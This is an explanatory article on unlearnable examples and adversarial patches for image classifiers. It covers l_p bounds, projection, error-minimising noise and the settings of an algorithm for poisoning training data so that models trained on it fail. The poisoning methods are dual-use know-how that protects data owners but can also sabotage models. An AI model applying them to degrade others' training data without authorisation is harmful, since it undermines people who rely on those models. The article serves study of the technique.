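# Bounded input perturbations and patches that a classifier learns to rely on

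## What is a perturbation that a classifier learns to rely on?

An image classifier is a program that learns from images labelled by people to assign an image one label from a fixed list. If someone adds a small pattern to the training images, and the pattern varies with the label, the trained classifier can end up relying on the pattern and largely ignoring what the picture shows. The array of added values is called a perturbation, written δ (delta), and a perturbation confined to one region of the image is called a patch. Most of the evidence about these patterns comes from unlearnable examples, which are images that their owner perturbs before publishing so that a model trained on them performs poorly on ordinary photographs.

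CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Suppose every training image of a ship has the same four faint tints added, one in each quarter of the picture, and each of the other nine classes has its own four tints. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) describe a pattern of this kind in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* They choose the tints at random and change no pixel value by more than 8/255 of the brightness range, about 3%, which a viewer hardly notices.

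Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024), in *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, trained a ResNet-18 (a common 18-layer image network) on images with these tints, then tested it on new photographs with the tints added. When each photograph had the tint of its own class, the network labelled 99.99% of them correctly. When each had the tint of the next class on the list, it labelled 0.25% correctly. With the tint of a randomly chosen class, it labelled 10.42% correctly, close to the one in ten expected if the tint alone determined the answer. These figures count only correct answers, so they don't directly show which wrong label the network gave, but it probably labels a photograph of a frog with the ship tint as "ship".

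A network trained on the tinted images can still learn some information about the photographs themselves, although its last layer makes little use of it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues kept the inner layers of such networks and retrained only the last layer, using 5,000 unperturbed photographs. The best of these networks reached 48.09% accuracy, compared with 35.97% for a network whose inner layers had random values.

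### Loss and gradient

A classifier learns from a training set of images. A separate test set measures how well it does on images it wasn't trained on, and its accuracy on test images without the perturbation is its clean accuracy. The classifier is a function f with adjustable parameters θ. For an image x with correct label y, the loss L(f(x), y) measures how bad the output is. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. Training adjusts θ to lower the average loss over the training set.

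Training uses a gradient, which is a list of slopes. The gradient with respect to the parameters gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases, and training moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One can also hold the parameters fixed and treat the pixel values as the variables. The gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, then has one slope for each pixel value. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so its gradient has 3,072 slopes, which together show how to change the image to raise or lower the loss.

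Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* why changes too small to see can greatly affect a classifier's output. Suppose a classifier only computes a weighted sum of the pixel values. If every value moves by a small amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight. With ε = 8/255, n = 3,072 and m = 0.01 (chosen for illustration), the sum grows by almost 1, though each pixel value contributes only about 0.0003 on average. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. Deep networks aren't weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for the same method to work, moving each pixel value by ε in the direction given by the sign of its slope in ∇ₓL. One such step, with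 ε = 0.1 on rescaled CIFAR-10 images, made a network misclassify 87.15% of them.

### Adding to pixels and replacing them

An additive perturbation changes the image x into

x' = x + δ.

For a patch one also needs a mask m, an array of the same shape as the image with 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else. Multiplication with the mask goes entry by entry. If the patch is added to the pixels, the result is

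x' = x + m·δ,

and if it replaces them, the result is

x' = (1 − m)·x + m·δ.

If a pixel inside the patch has brightness 0.40 and δ is 0.03 there, adding δ gives 0.43, a change too small to notice. Replacing the pixel with δ gives 0.03, which is nearly black. Replacement discards the original pixel values and uses δ as the new image content, so limiting the size of δ no longer keeps the change small.

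Stickers on real objects are replacements. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, whose mask notation this is, kept their square patches out of the central 10 × 10 pixels of the image, because a patch that covers the object would cause errors for an uninteresting reason. Faint patches in training data are usually additions. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, limited theirs to 8/255 and put them at random places in CIFAR-10 training images, with one pattern for each class. Patches of 16 × 16 pixels, a quarter of the picture, brought clean accuracy down to 19.19%, against about 95% after training on unperturbed images. A pattern over the whole picture did only slightly better at 16.42%. With 8 × 8 patches, clean accuracy was still 87.23%, so at this faintness a sixteenth of the picture was too little.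 (The relation isn't perfectly regular: 24 × 24 patches gave 26.42%, which is worse than the smaller 16 × 16 ones.)

### How many images share one pattern

A sample-wise perturbation is specific to one image, so image i receives its own δᵢ. A class-wise perturbation is shared by all images with the same label, so an image with label y receives δ_y. A universal perturbation is the same δ for every image. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, there are 50,000 sample-wise patterns, ten class-wise patterns or one universal pattern.

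If every training image of every class carries an identical δ, the pattern is unrelated to the label, and a classifier can't lower its loss by detecting it. A single pattern becomes informative once some classes carry it and others don't. Huang and colleagues added one pattern to all the training images of birds and left the other nine classes clean. The resulting network misclassified almost all clean test images of birds, but it still recognised the other classes and didn't mistake them for birds. One would expect this result if the network had learned to identify birds by the pattern, since clean test images lack it.

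Sample-wise perturbations also have this effect, even though no two images share the same one. Huang and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 19.93% on CIFAR-10 with sample-wise perturbations. They also computed a separate perturbation for each CIFAR-10 ship and added the perturbed ships to CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The network recognised about 60% of clean ships early in training but could no longer recognise them by the end. Perturbations that differ from image to image can still have something in common within a class that a classifier can use.

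### Fixed models and trained models

Much of the literature on perturbations studies a classifier that has already been trained and whose parameters no longer change. An attacker searches for a δ that exploits whatever the classifier already responds to. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) used 10,000 photographs to compute one faint δ for each of six well-known networks. Adding it to 50,000 other photographs changed the output label for between 77.8% and 93.7% of them, depending on the network. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) printed a sticker and laid it on a table next to a banana. The network VGG16 had answered "banana" with 97% confidence before the sticker was added, and then answered "toaster" with 99%. VGG16 had never trained on the sticker, and its sensitivity to such shapes was a by-product of learning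 from ordinary photographs.

With the tinted ships, the order is reversed because the pattern exists before training. The classifier learns to link the pattern with the label by training on images that contain it, so this is the only case where we can say that it has learned to rely on the perturbation. A network trained on clean photographs would have no basis for connecting those four tints with ships, and Huang and colleagues note that such networks tolerate small random noise well.

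To attack a fixed model, the designer needs access to that model or similar ones, whereas planting a pattern requires access to the training images. The model that will learn from those images may not exist yet, so the designer takes gradients from a stand-in, called the surrogate model. An attack on a fixed model succeeds if the model errs when the pattern is present, but an unlearnable example succeeds if the model errs when the pattern is absent, as it is in the photographs that people will later want to classify. The network in the tinted-ships example was almost never wrong when the right pattern was present.

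### Raising the loss and lowering it

"Adversarial-style" is a fair description of these patterns because designers often compute them in the same way as adversarial examples, the slightly altered inputs that make a finished classifier fail. The standard method, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* recommended as the strongest attack that uses only gradients, repeats the step

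x' ← Π(x' + α·sign(∇ₓL)),

where α is the step size and Π pulls the image back whenever the total change exceeds its limit. Each step raises the loss on the correct label. Huang and colleagues use

x' ← Π(x' − α·sign(∇ₓL)),

with a minus sign, so that each step lowers the loss. They alternate these steps with short bouts of training the surrogate model, which lowers the same loss. The idea is that an image with almost no loss leaves training almost nothing to correct. The pattern already accounts for the label, and the network gets little push to learn what a ship looks like.

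The choice to raise or lower the loss is independent of the choice to perturb a fixed model's inputs or a model's training data. In *Unadversarial Examples*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) lowered the loss of a fixed model to help it. Their method was meant for someone who controls both the classifier and the objects it has to recognise, such as a drone operator who can repaint the landing pad. They designed one patch per class for a trained ResNet-50, and a patch a twentieth the size of the image raised its accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, by 26.3%. The network learned nothing from the patches, which suited what it had already learned.

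Perturbations that raise the loss can also stop a network from learning when they are added to training data. Huang and colleagues had found that sample-wise perturbations of this type, made in 20 steps, didn't do so. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) cites later work in which 250 steps were enough. The earlier perturbations therefore seem to have failed because they were made in too few steps, not because they raised the loss.

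A pattern also doesn't have to come from a gradient. The tints on the ships, for example, were random. Huang and colleagues found that random class-wise noise also kept a network from learning useful features, but mainly after the fifteenth pass through the data, so stopping training at that point could avoid most of the harm. Their optimised patterns worked throughout training. On this evidence, optimisation makes the effect stronger and harder to avoid, but the effect requires only a pattern that predicts the label and a model that trains on it.

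### Origins

Universal perturbations, introduced in 2016, and adversarial patches, introduced in 2017, both targeted models that had already been trained. In 2021, Huang and colleagues introduced the term "unlearnable examples" along with error-minimising noise, their name for perturbations that lower the loss. In the review *SoK*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trace the practice of perturbing training images to spoil them for others to earlier methods that raised the loss, starting with TensorClog in 2019. Their list of later methods runs to 2026 and includes perturbations for text, speech, music, video and three-dimensional point clouds, though most entries concern images.

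## What does an l_p bound allow, and how is it enforced?

An l_p bound caps a single number that measures the size of a perturbation. In the examples so far, that number was the largest change to any pixel value, and the cap was usually 8/255. Pixel values here run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), but image files store them as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so this cap allows each stored value to change by up to 8 in either direction. Other values of p measure size differently, so they allow different patterns.

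### Norms and balls

For a perturbation δ with entries δ_1, ..., δ_d, the three norms in common use are

‖δ‖_1 = |δ_1| + ... + |δ_d|,

‖δ‖_2 = √(δ_1² + ... + δ_d²),

‖δ‖_∞ = the largest |δ_i|.

The l_1 and l_2 norms are cases of the general formula (Σ|δ_i|^p)^(1/p), which approaches the l_∞ norm as p grows. Many papers also write ‖δ‖_0 for the number of nonzero entries. This count isn't a norm, because doubling δ must double any norm but leaves the count unchanged. For δ = (0.05, −0.01), the l_1 norm is 0.06, the l_2 norm about 0.051, the l_∞ norm 0.05 and the l_0 count 2.

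The l_p ball of radius ε contains every δ whose l_p norm is at most ε. For an input with two pixel values, the l_∞ ball is a square with sides of length 2ε, and at its corners both values change by the full ε. The l_2 ball is a disc, so if one value changes by ε, the other cannot change. The l_1 ball is a diamond with its corners on the axes, and the sizes of the two changes add up to at most ε. For the same ε, the diamond lies inside the disc and the disc inside the square. The perturbations with an l_0 count of at most 1 form a cross made of the two axes, since one value can change by any amount while the other stays the same.

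Because the balls differ so much in size, each norm has its own customary radius. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives 8/255 for l_∞ and 0.5 for l_2 as standard, and uses 12 for l_1. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the l_∞ bound lets every value move by up to eight brightness levels. The l_2 bound lets every value move by about 2.3 levels, or a single value by half the brightness range. The l_1 bound lets every value move by about one level, or twelve values (four pixels in three colours) by the full range. An l_∞ bound therefore suits a faint pattern over the whole picture, and an l_1 bound suits strong changes in a few places.

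Maini and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* that an l_1 bound also covers l_0 perturbations of the same radius. No pixel value can change by more than 1, so a perturbation that changes twelve of them has an l_1 norm of at most 12.

### Projection

An optimiser that only follows the gradient will soon leave the ball. Huang and colleagues used 20 steps of size ε/10 for their sample-wise perturbations, enough to carry a pixel value to 2ε if nothing held it back. After each step they project, which moves a δ outside the ball to the nearest point inside it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, write the projection as

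Π(δ) = the δ' with ‖δ'‖_p ≤ ε that minimises ‖δ' − δ‖_2.

"Nearest" refers to ordinary straight-line distance whatever the value of p. A δ that is already inside the ball doesn't move.

For l_∞, projection clips each entry of δ separately to the interval from −ε to ε. With ε = 8/255 ≈ 0.0314, projecting δ = (0.05, −0.01) gives (0.0314, −0.01), because only the first entry is outside the interval.

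For l_2, projection multiplies the whole array by ε/‖δ‖_2. In the example, the factor is 0.0314/0.0510 ≈ 0.615, which gives about (0.0308, −0.0062). Rescaling keeps the pattern's five-to-one proportions, which clipping reduced to about three to one.

For l_1, projection uses soft thresholding, which shrinks the absolute value of every entry by the same amount λ, keeps the signs, and sets to zero any entry whose absolute value is below λ. λ is chosen so that the absolute values sum to exactly ε. In the example, λ ≈ 0.0186 is larger than the second entry's absolute value, so the result is (0.0314, 0). Because the small entries reach zero first, l_1 projection tends to leave perturbations with many zeros. For l_0, projection keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values unchanged and sets the rest to zero.

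### The pixel range and rounding

Every value in the perturbed image also has to stay between 0 and 1. A pixel value of 0.98 can't rise by 0.0314, so a second clip stops it at 1 and the actual change is 0.02. For l_∞, the two limits combine into one clip per pixel value, to the interval from max(0, x − ε) to min(1, x + ε). When many images share one δ, the second clip has to act on each image after δ is added, so the resulting pattern differs slightly between a very bright photograph and a dark one.

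With l_1, the order of operations matters. Suppose an image has two values, x = (0.9, 0.5), the l_1 budget is 0.5, and a gradient step has produced δ = (0.6, 0.4). Soft thresholding gives (0.35, 0.15). The first value can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches full brightness, so clipping to the valid range then cuts δ to (0.1, 0.15) and leaves half the budget unused. The nearest point to (0.6, 0.4) that satisfies both limits is (0.1, 0.4), which uses the whole budget. Croce and Hein found that earlier l_1 attacks on fixed models had projected and then clipped in this way, so they could not reach part of the permitted set. Switching to the exact projection made the attacks stronger in almost all their comparisons. The exact projection takes about as long to compute as soft thresholding alone. These attacks raise the loss, but the same geometry applies to a designer who lowers it.

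Saving the image rounds every value to a whole level. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, ignored this during optimisation and rounded at the end, which slightly weakened their adversarial examples. They could restore the strength by searching nearby whole-number images, changing one pixel value at a time. Their perturbations were small enough for rounding to matter, but it should matter less at 8/255, where the rounding error is at most half a level, or a sixteenth of the budget.

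An l_∞ bound of eight levels still holds after rounding, because a change of at most eight levels rounds to at most eight. Rounding can break an l_2 bound, however. For example, the projected δ of (0.0308, −0.0062) is (7.84, −1.57) in levels, which rounds to (8, −2) and raises the l_2 norm from 0.0314 to 0.0323.

### The steepest step and the largest possible shift

The choice of norm also determines the best direction for each step. Near the current image the loss is roughly linear, so a small step s changes it by about g·s, the sum of the products g_i·s_i, where g is the input gradient ∇ₓL. Among all steps whose l_p norm is at most α, the one that lowers the loss fastest is

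- for l_∞, s = −α·sign(g), which moves every value by α;
- for l_2, s = −α·g/‖g‖_2, which moves each value in proportion to its slope;
- for l_1, s = −α·sign(g_j)·e_j, which moves only the value j with the steepest slope (e_j has a 1 in place j and zeros elsewhere).

With g = (3, −1) and α = 0.01, the l_∞ step is (−0.01, 0.01) and lowers the loss by about 0.04. The l_2 step is about (−0.0095, 0.0032) and lowers it by about 0.032. The l_1 step is (−0.01, 0) and lowers it by about 0.03.

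Changing one value at a time is slow when there are 3,072 of them, as Maini and colleagues note, and practical l_1 methods change several at once. Croce and Hein show that the pixel range partly justifies this. A single value can't use up a budget of 12, because it reaches the end of its range after a change of at most 1. The steepest step therefore also has to change the value with the next steepest slope, and so on. For random images, they calculate that this step changes more than 2ε values on average, or more than 24 at ε = 12. Their own method starts by changing a fifth of all values and then reduces that number.

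The three reductions in the example are 0.01 times 4, 3.16 and 3, and these are the l_1, l_2 and l_∞ norms of g. The pairing holds in general. Suppose a classifier computes a linear score w·x, with one weight per pixel value. Adding δ shifts the score by w·δ, and the largest shift that an l_p ball of radius ε allows is

ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

When p = ∞, q = 1. Each product w_i·δ_i is at most ε|w_i|, so the sum is at most ε‖w‖_1, and δ = ε·sign(w) reaches this limit. When p = 1, q = ∞. The sum is at most the largest |w_i| times the total change, and putting the whole change on that one value reaches this limit. When p = 2, q is also 2, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_2‖δ‖_2, with equality when δ points along w. For other values of p between 1 and ∞, the limit follows from Hölder's inequality, and the best δ has entries proportional in size to |w_i|^(q−1). The l_q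 norm is the dual norm of the l_p norm, and *Partial Differential Equation Regularization for Supervised Machine Learning* (Oberman, 2019) derives the sign step and the normalised-gradient step from the same maximum. These calculations ignore the pixel range, which can only reduce the shift.

The calculation by Goodfellow and colleagues in the previous section is the case p = ∞, since their m·n is the sum of the sizes of the weights. In that example, the l_∞ bound allowed a shift of almost 1. With the same weights, the l_2 bound of 0.5 allows a shift of 0.28 and the l_1 bound of 12 allows 0.12. If one weight has size 1 and the others are zero, the l_∞ bound allows 0.03 and the l_2 bound allows 0.5. Which bound allows the largest shift therefore depends on how the weights are spread.

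### Comparing budgets

If a designer changes every value by the full ε that an l_∞ bound allows, the perturbation has an l_2 norm of ε√d, where d is the number of values. For a fixed ε, this norm grows with the size of the image or patch.

| Perturbed area (three colours) | Values | ε in l_∞ | Largest l_1 norm | Largest l_2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 patch | 192 | 8/255 | 6.0 | 0.43 |
| 16 × 16 patch | 768 | 8/255 | 24.1 | 0.87 |
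| Whole 32 × 32 image | 3,072 | 8/255 | 96.4 | 1.74 |
| Whole 224 × 224 image | 150,528 | 16/255 | 9,445 | 24.3 |

Huang and colleagues raise the bound to 16/255 for ImageNet photographs, which researchers often resize to 224 × 224 pixels. Between the last two rows, the larger ε accounts for a factor of two and the larger image for a factor of seven. An l_2 bound that is loose for a CIFAR image is therefore tight for a larger photograph.

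The table also shows a problem with comparing patch sizes. Huang and colleagues used the same ε for every patch, so their 8 × 8 patch had only a quarter of the l_2 budget of the full-picture pattern. The patch would have needed changes of 32/255 to match that budget.

Kim and Sandoval-Segura measured how much of this room some CIFAR-10 perturbations take up. The class-wise tints from the ship example have an average l_2 norm of 1.72, close to the maximum of 1.74, as expected when every value moves by about eight levels. Error-minimising perturbations average 1.49, equivalent to moving every value by about seven levels, so optimisation has pushed most of the pattern close to the edge of the ball. Another method, which generates its noise with a sliding window and limits the l_2 norm, averages only 0.99, but its largest change is 0.09, or 23 levels, about three times the largest change in the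 other two.

### Penalties and limits on area

Instead of forbidding large perturbations, one can charge for them. In an appendix, Huang and colleagues replace the bound with a penalty and minimise

c‖δ‖_2² + L(f(x + δ), y)

with c = 1. This needs no projection, so a general-purpose optimiser can solve it. The perturbations still made CIFAR-10 images unlearnable, slightly less effectively than those from projected steps. The penalty may not be the reason, since the two runs also differed in the number of steps (200 against 20) and in how long the surrogate model trained in between.

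With a penalty, the limit on the perturbation's size depends on the image. At δ = 0, the penalized loss is L(f(x), y), and the best δ can't make it higher, so ‖δ‖_2 is at most √(L(f(x), y)/c). This limit is 1.52 if the surrogate model assigns the correct label a probability of 0.1, and 0.32 if it assigns 0.9. An l_∞ bound of 8/255 allows an l_2 norm of up to 1.74 for both images, with no penalty for larger perturbations within the bound. The penalty also doesn't cap the change to any single pixel value, so a few values could change a lot.

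The two approaches are related, because a δ that minimises the penalised loss also has the lowest loss of all perturbations no larger than itself. If another perturbation no larger than δ had a lower loss, its penalised loss would be lower too. But the size of δ isn't known in advance, and c needs tuning. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) computes universal perturbations against CLIP models, which match images with text. Its l_2 version adds c‖δ‖_2 to the loss and lowers c from 0.025 to 0.015 as the pool of surrogate models grows from 16 to 64.

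Patches that replace pixels are usually limited in area but not in amplitude. X-Transfer optimises the shape of its patch through a mask m, whose entries can take any value between 0 and 1. The loss includes a penalty proportional to ‖m‖_1. When every entry is 0 or 1, this norm equals the number of covered pixels, so the penalty is proportional to the patch's area. Another term keeps the mask and the pattern smooth.

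An 8 × 8 replacement can change 192 values by up to 1 each, giving an l_2 norm of up to 13.9, whereas an addition limited to 8/255 can reach only 0.43 over the same values. Brown and colleagues accepted that people would see their sticker and argued that viewers might take it for art. They also described a disguised version that must stay within ε of a chosen starting picture in the l_∞ norm. That bound keeps the sticker close to a harmless-looking design but does not limit how much it differs from the scene it covers. In their experiments, they instead minimised the l_2 distance to a tie-dye pattern, and the disguised patch kept much of its effectiveness.

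### Does a small norm mean an invisible change?

Huang and colleagues state that changes within 8/255 are imperceptible to humans, citing earlier adversarial research. This is roughly right for faint noise, but a norm can't guarantee it because the norm doesn't measure where the changes are or what they look like together.

The l_p norm of a change to an image can be a poor measure of how visible the change is. If a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, every value changes by 1, the largest change possible, but hardly anyone would notice. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes this point about slight shifts and rotations. It also describes the opposite case, in which a change with a small norm removes an important edge and alters what people see. An l_p norm treats all pixels alike, though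 some matter much more to a viewer than others.

A perturbation can have a small l_2 norm and still be visible. The One-Pixel Shortcut method, which makes data unlearnable, changes a single pixel, the same one in every image of a class. Kim and Sandoval-Segura measured its average l_2 norm as 1.07, lower than the 1.49 of error-minimising perturbations. Yet they describe the pixel as noticeable, and its largest change is 0.68, more than twenty times the usual l_∞ limit.

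Experiments with viewers support the same conclusion. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) collected human ratings of adversarial examples and concluded that l_p norms don't correlate with human judgement. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural study in which no l_p norm, for p from 0 to ∞, matched how people perceived small image changes. Several proposed replacements also failed, including structural similarity (SSIM, which compares local patterns) and distances between a neural network's internal responses.

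*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) is more favourable to LPIPS, a distance computed from a network's internal responses that equals 0 for identical images. The paper tested seven types of attack at three strengths each, and LPIPS correlated with how easily people noticed them (r = 0.94). The two results may be compatible, since a measure can rank quite different attacks well and still misjudge small changes to a particular image. I would trust LPIPS more for comparing methods than for establishing that a given picture looks unchanged.

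Perturbations with the same l_∞ bound differ considerably in LPIPS. *Unlearnable Faces* (2026) compares methods for protecting face photographs, all limited to 8/255, and finds values of 0.104 for error-minimising perturbations, 0.161 for its own method and 0.240 for a third. A fourth method, which limits the l_2 norm instead, changes some pixel values by up to 43.7/255. The paper still describes all the perturbations as imperceptible at the pictures' original size.

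*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) doesn't claim that its perturbations at 8/255 are invisible, because on a minority of images they can be seen on close inspection. The perturbations have an average LPIPS of 0.067, between the 0.006 of an almost lossless JPEG copy and the 0.074 of a two-pixel crop and resize.

Combining norms could rule out the most conspicuous patterns. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) added a cap on local pixel changes to an l_1 attack, and the resulting images were closer to the originals by LPIPS and a similar measure, but it didn't establish whether people find the changes harder to detect. Tightening a bound can also make unlearnable examples less effective. In *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026), a smaller ε made the images look cleaner but left the models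 trained on them more accurate.

### Perturbations that aren't additions

Some changes to an image are simple to describe but awkward to express as a bounded δ. *CUDA* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) blurs the training images with a different filter for each class. A filter replaces each pixel value with a weighted sum of itself and its neighbours. If a row of pixels reads 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, averaging each value with its two neighbours gives 0, 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1, 1. The flat parts stay the same, and the two pixels at the edge each change by a third of the brightness range.

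One can still define δ as the difference between the blurred image and the original, but it follows the edges of each photograph, so two ships blurred with the same filter have quite different δ. The images of a class share the filter, and the designer controls the size of the change through it. For CIFAR-10, Sadasivan and colleagues use filters of 3 × 3 pixels and a blur parameter of 0.3, and a higher parameter makes the data harder to learn from. One filter for all images didn't make the data unlearnable, so the filter has to depend on the class, as with additive patterns.

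Kim and Sandoval-Segura measured an average l_2 norm of 6.63 and an average largest change of 0.54 for these images. An l_∞ ball would need a radius of about 138 levels to contain them, and it would then also contain noise strong enough to hide the photograph. The blur is visible, but people can still tell what the picture shows, and its inventors use this to justify exceeding the usual bounds. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* also includes a version of these images limited to 8/255. Any such version must shrink the largest changes, which lie at strong edges, to about a seventeenth of their original size.

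## Which objective produces such a perturbation?

Most perturbations in an l_p ball do nothing useful. To find one that a later classifier will rely on, a designer needs an objective, a number that the optimiser raises or lowers while keeping δ inside the ball.

### The two-level problem

Ideally, the designer would test each candidate δ by training a network on the perturbed images until its loss stops falling, and then measuring how badly it does on clean photographs. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, write this as

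max over δ in the ball of E[L(f_θ*(x), y)],

where θ* = the θ that minimises Σ L(f_θ(x_i + δ_i), y_i).

E is the average over clean images, and the sum runs over the perturbed training images. The problem has two levels because changing δ also changes the trained parameters θ*.

A good solution gives a network that does well on its perturbed training images and badly on clean photographs. A network that had memorised its training photographs one by one would do the same without relying on δ. Removing δ from the training images separates the two cases, since a network that had memorised the photographs should still recognise them. When Fowl and colleagues ran this check on perturbations they had designed, a ResNet-18 correctly labelled 99.99% of the perturbed training images but only 6.16% of the same images without the perturbation.

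To improve δ step by step, the designer needs to know how the clean loss changes with δ. Clean images don't contain δ, so it affects their loss only through the trained parameters:

dL_clean/dδ = (∂L_clean/∂θ) · (dθ*/dδ).

The last factor builds up over the whole training run. Suppose each training step is θ_(t+1) = θ_t − η·g, where η is the step size and g is the gradient of the training loss with respect to θ. Then

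dθ_(t+1)/dδ = dθ_t/dδ − η·(∂g/∂θ · dθ_t/dδ + ∂g/∂δ),

so the effect of δ on the parameters at each step depends on its effect at the step before. Sixty passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 images take about 23,500 steps. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, and storing them all at every step, at four bytes each, would take about a terabyte. All this work yields one improvement to δ, after which the network has to train again from the beginning.

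A designer can solve the training problem exactly for some simpler classifiers, but Fowl and colleagues consider the direct approach intractable for neural networks. They also cite an earlier method that followed only a few training steps and that its inventors found ineffective against deep networks.

Designers usually don't know the later network's architecture, initial weights or training schedule, so even an exact solution would fit only the one training run they assumed. They therefore use a surrogate model and hope that the resulting perturbation also works on the later network.

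### Lowering the training loss

The expensive factor drops out if the designer uses the training loss in place of the clean loss. Write the training loss as

J(θ, δ) = (1/n) Σ L(f_θ(x_i + δ_i), y_i).

When δ changes and the network retrains, J changes at the rate

dJ/dδ = (∂J/∂θ) · (dθ*/dδ) + ∂J/∂δ.

At the end of training, θ* minimises J, so ∂J/∂θ is zero and only ∂J/∂δ remains. This is the ordinary input gradient of a fixed network, which takes one backward pass to compute. This simplification doesn't apply to the clean loss, because θ* doesn't minimise it.

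Huang and colleagues choose δ to lower J, the same quantity that training lowers. Each δ_i affects only the loss of its own image, so the minimum over all the perturbations splits into a separate minimum for each image:

min over θ of (1/n) Σ [ min over ‖δ_i‖_p ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x_i + δ_i), y_i) ].

The min-min objective produces these perturbations, which are called error-minimising perturbations. With class-wise noise, all the images of a class share one perturbation δ, so the inner minimisation is over their combined loss.

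*To See is Not to Learn* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same objective to models that answer questions about pictures. The paper describes this objective as a tractable stand-in for the two-level problem. Lowering the training loss through δ gives the network a shortcut, and the clean loss should rise as a by-product.

However, the formula doesn't guarantee that by-product. In their paper on Bayes error, Zhang and colleagues object that such methods rest on heuristics and have no formal guarantee. Ordinary training also ends with a low training loss. A large network can fit the clean CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly, so δ = 0 already comes close to solving the min-min problem. Whether the method finds a useful pattern therefore depends on how it searches.

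### The algorithm step by step

In Huang and colleagues' alternating method, one round goes as follows.

1. Take the next batch of training images and add the current perturbations, δ_i for sample-wise noise or the class pattern δ_y for class-wise noise.
2. Adjust the surrogate's parameters once to lower its loss on this perturbed batch. Repeat both steps until the surrogate has made M adjustments.
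3. Hold the surrogate fixed and go through the images. For each one, take T sign steps of size α that lower the loss on the correct label, keeping δ within the bound.
4. Count how many of the perturbed images the surrogate still misclassifies. If the share is below the stopping error λ, keep δ and stop. Otherwise, start another round.

The surrogate for all their main experiments is a ResNet-18. The settings for CIFAR-10, which also appear in the commands that Huang and colleagues published with their code, are:

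| Setting | Sample-wise noise | Class-wise noise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patterns | 50,000 | 10 |
| Pixel values to optimise | 153.6 million | 30,720 |
| Images used to compute them | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Bound ε | 8 levels | 8 levels |
| Surrogate steps per round, M | 10 | 10 |
| Perturbation steps per image, T | 20 | 1 |
| Step size α | 0.8 levels | 0.8 levels |
| Stopping error λ | 1% | 10% |
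| Cost, compared with training a network | about 60% | about 10% |

Class-wise noise is updated with only one step per image, because several steps in a row would fit the shared pattern to that image. For the larger datasets, M increases to 20 (CIFAR-100) and 100 (a subset of ImageNet).

The two kinds of update probably reinforce each other. At first, the surrogate's weights are close to random, and the pixel steps use whatever weak associations between pixels and labels those weights happen to encode. The next ten training steps strengthen the weights that respond to those pixel changes, because this lowers the loss quickly. The following pixel steps then use these stronger weights. After a few rounds, the surrogate classifies the perturbed images correctly, mostly because of the perturbation.

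### Why the surrogate must not train too far

Huang and colleagues state that the surrogate should take far fewer training steps than usual. In their settings, it takes ten steps with batches of 128, which use 1,280 images. For sample-wise noise, the update to δ that follows takes 20 steps on each of 50,000 images, or a million gradient computations. Nearly all of the reduction in loss therefore has to come from δ.

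The reported amount of computation suggests that the whole process is short. Taking 20 steps per image requires 20 passes through the data in each round. Huang and colleagues train their CIFAR-10 networks for 60 passes, and 60% of that is 36. If a perturbation step takes about as much computation as a training step, or somewhat less, there is room for two or three rounds. The surrogate would then take only 20 or 30 training steps, compared with about 23,500 in a normal run.

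If the surrogate trained to the end between updates, it would learn to recognise ships from the photographs themselves, and its loss would be almost zero without any perturbation. The pixel steps would still move δ, since they use only the sign of each slope and not its size, but towards whatever the surrogate had learned about ships. The pattern would then exaggerate real features of ships, which a later network could learn from it. Salman and colleagues produced their unadversarial patches by lowering the loss of a fully trained network, and the patches made objects easier to recognise.

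The rule has exceptions. The review *SoK*, by Zhang and colleagues, lists "hypocritical" perturbations, which lower the loss of a fixed surrogate. The pattern must then mislead for some other reason, such as being easier to detect than the features it imitates.

### Raising the loss

A designer can also choose δ to raise the training loss while the network tries to lower it:

max over δ of min over θ of J(θ, δ).

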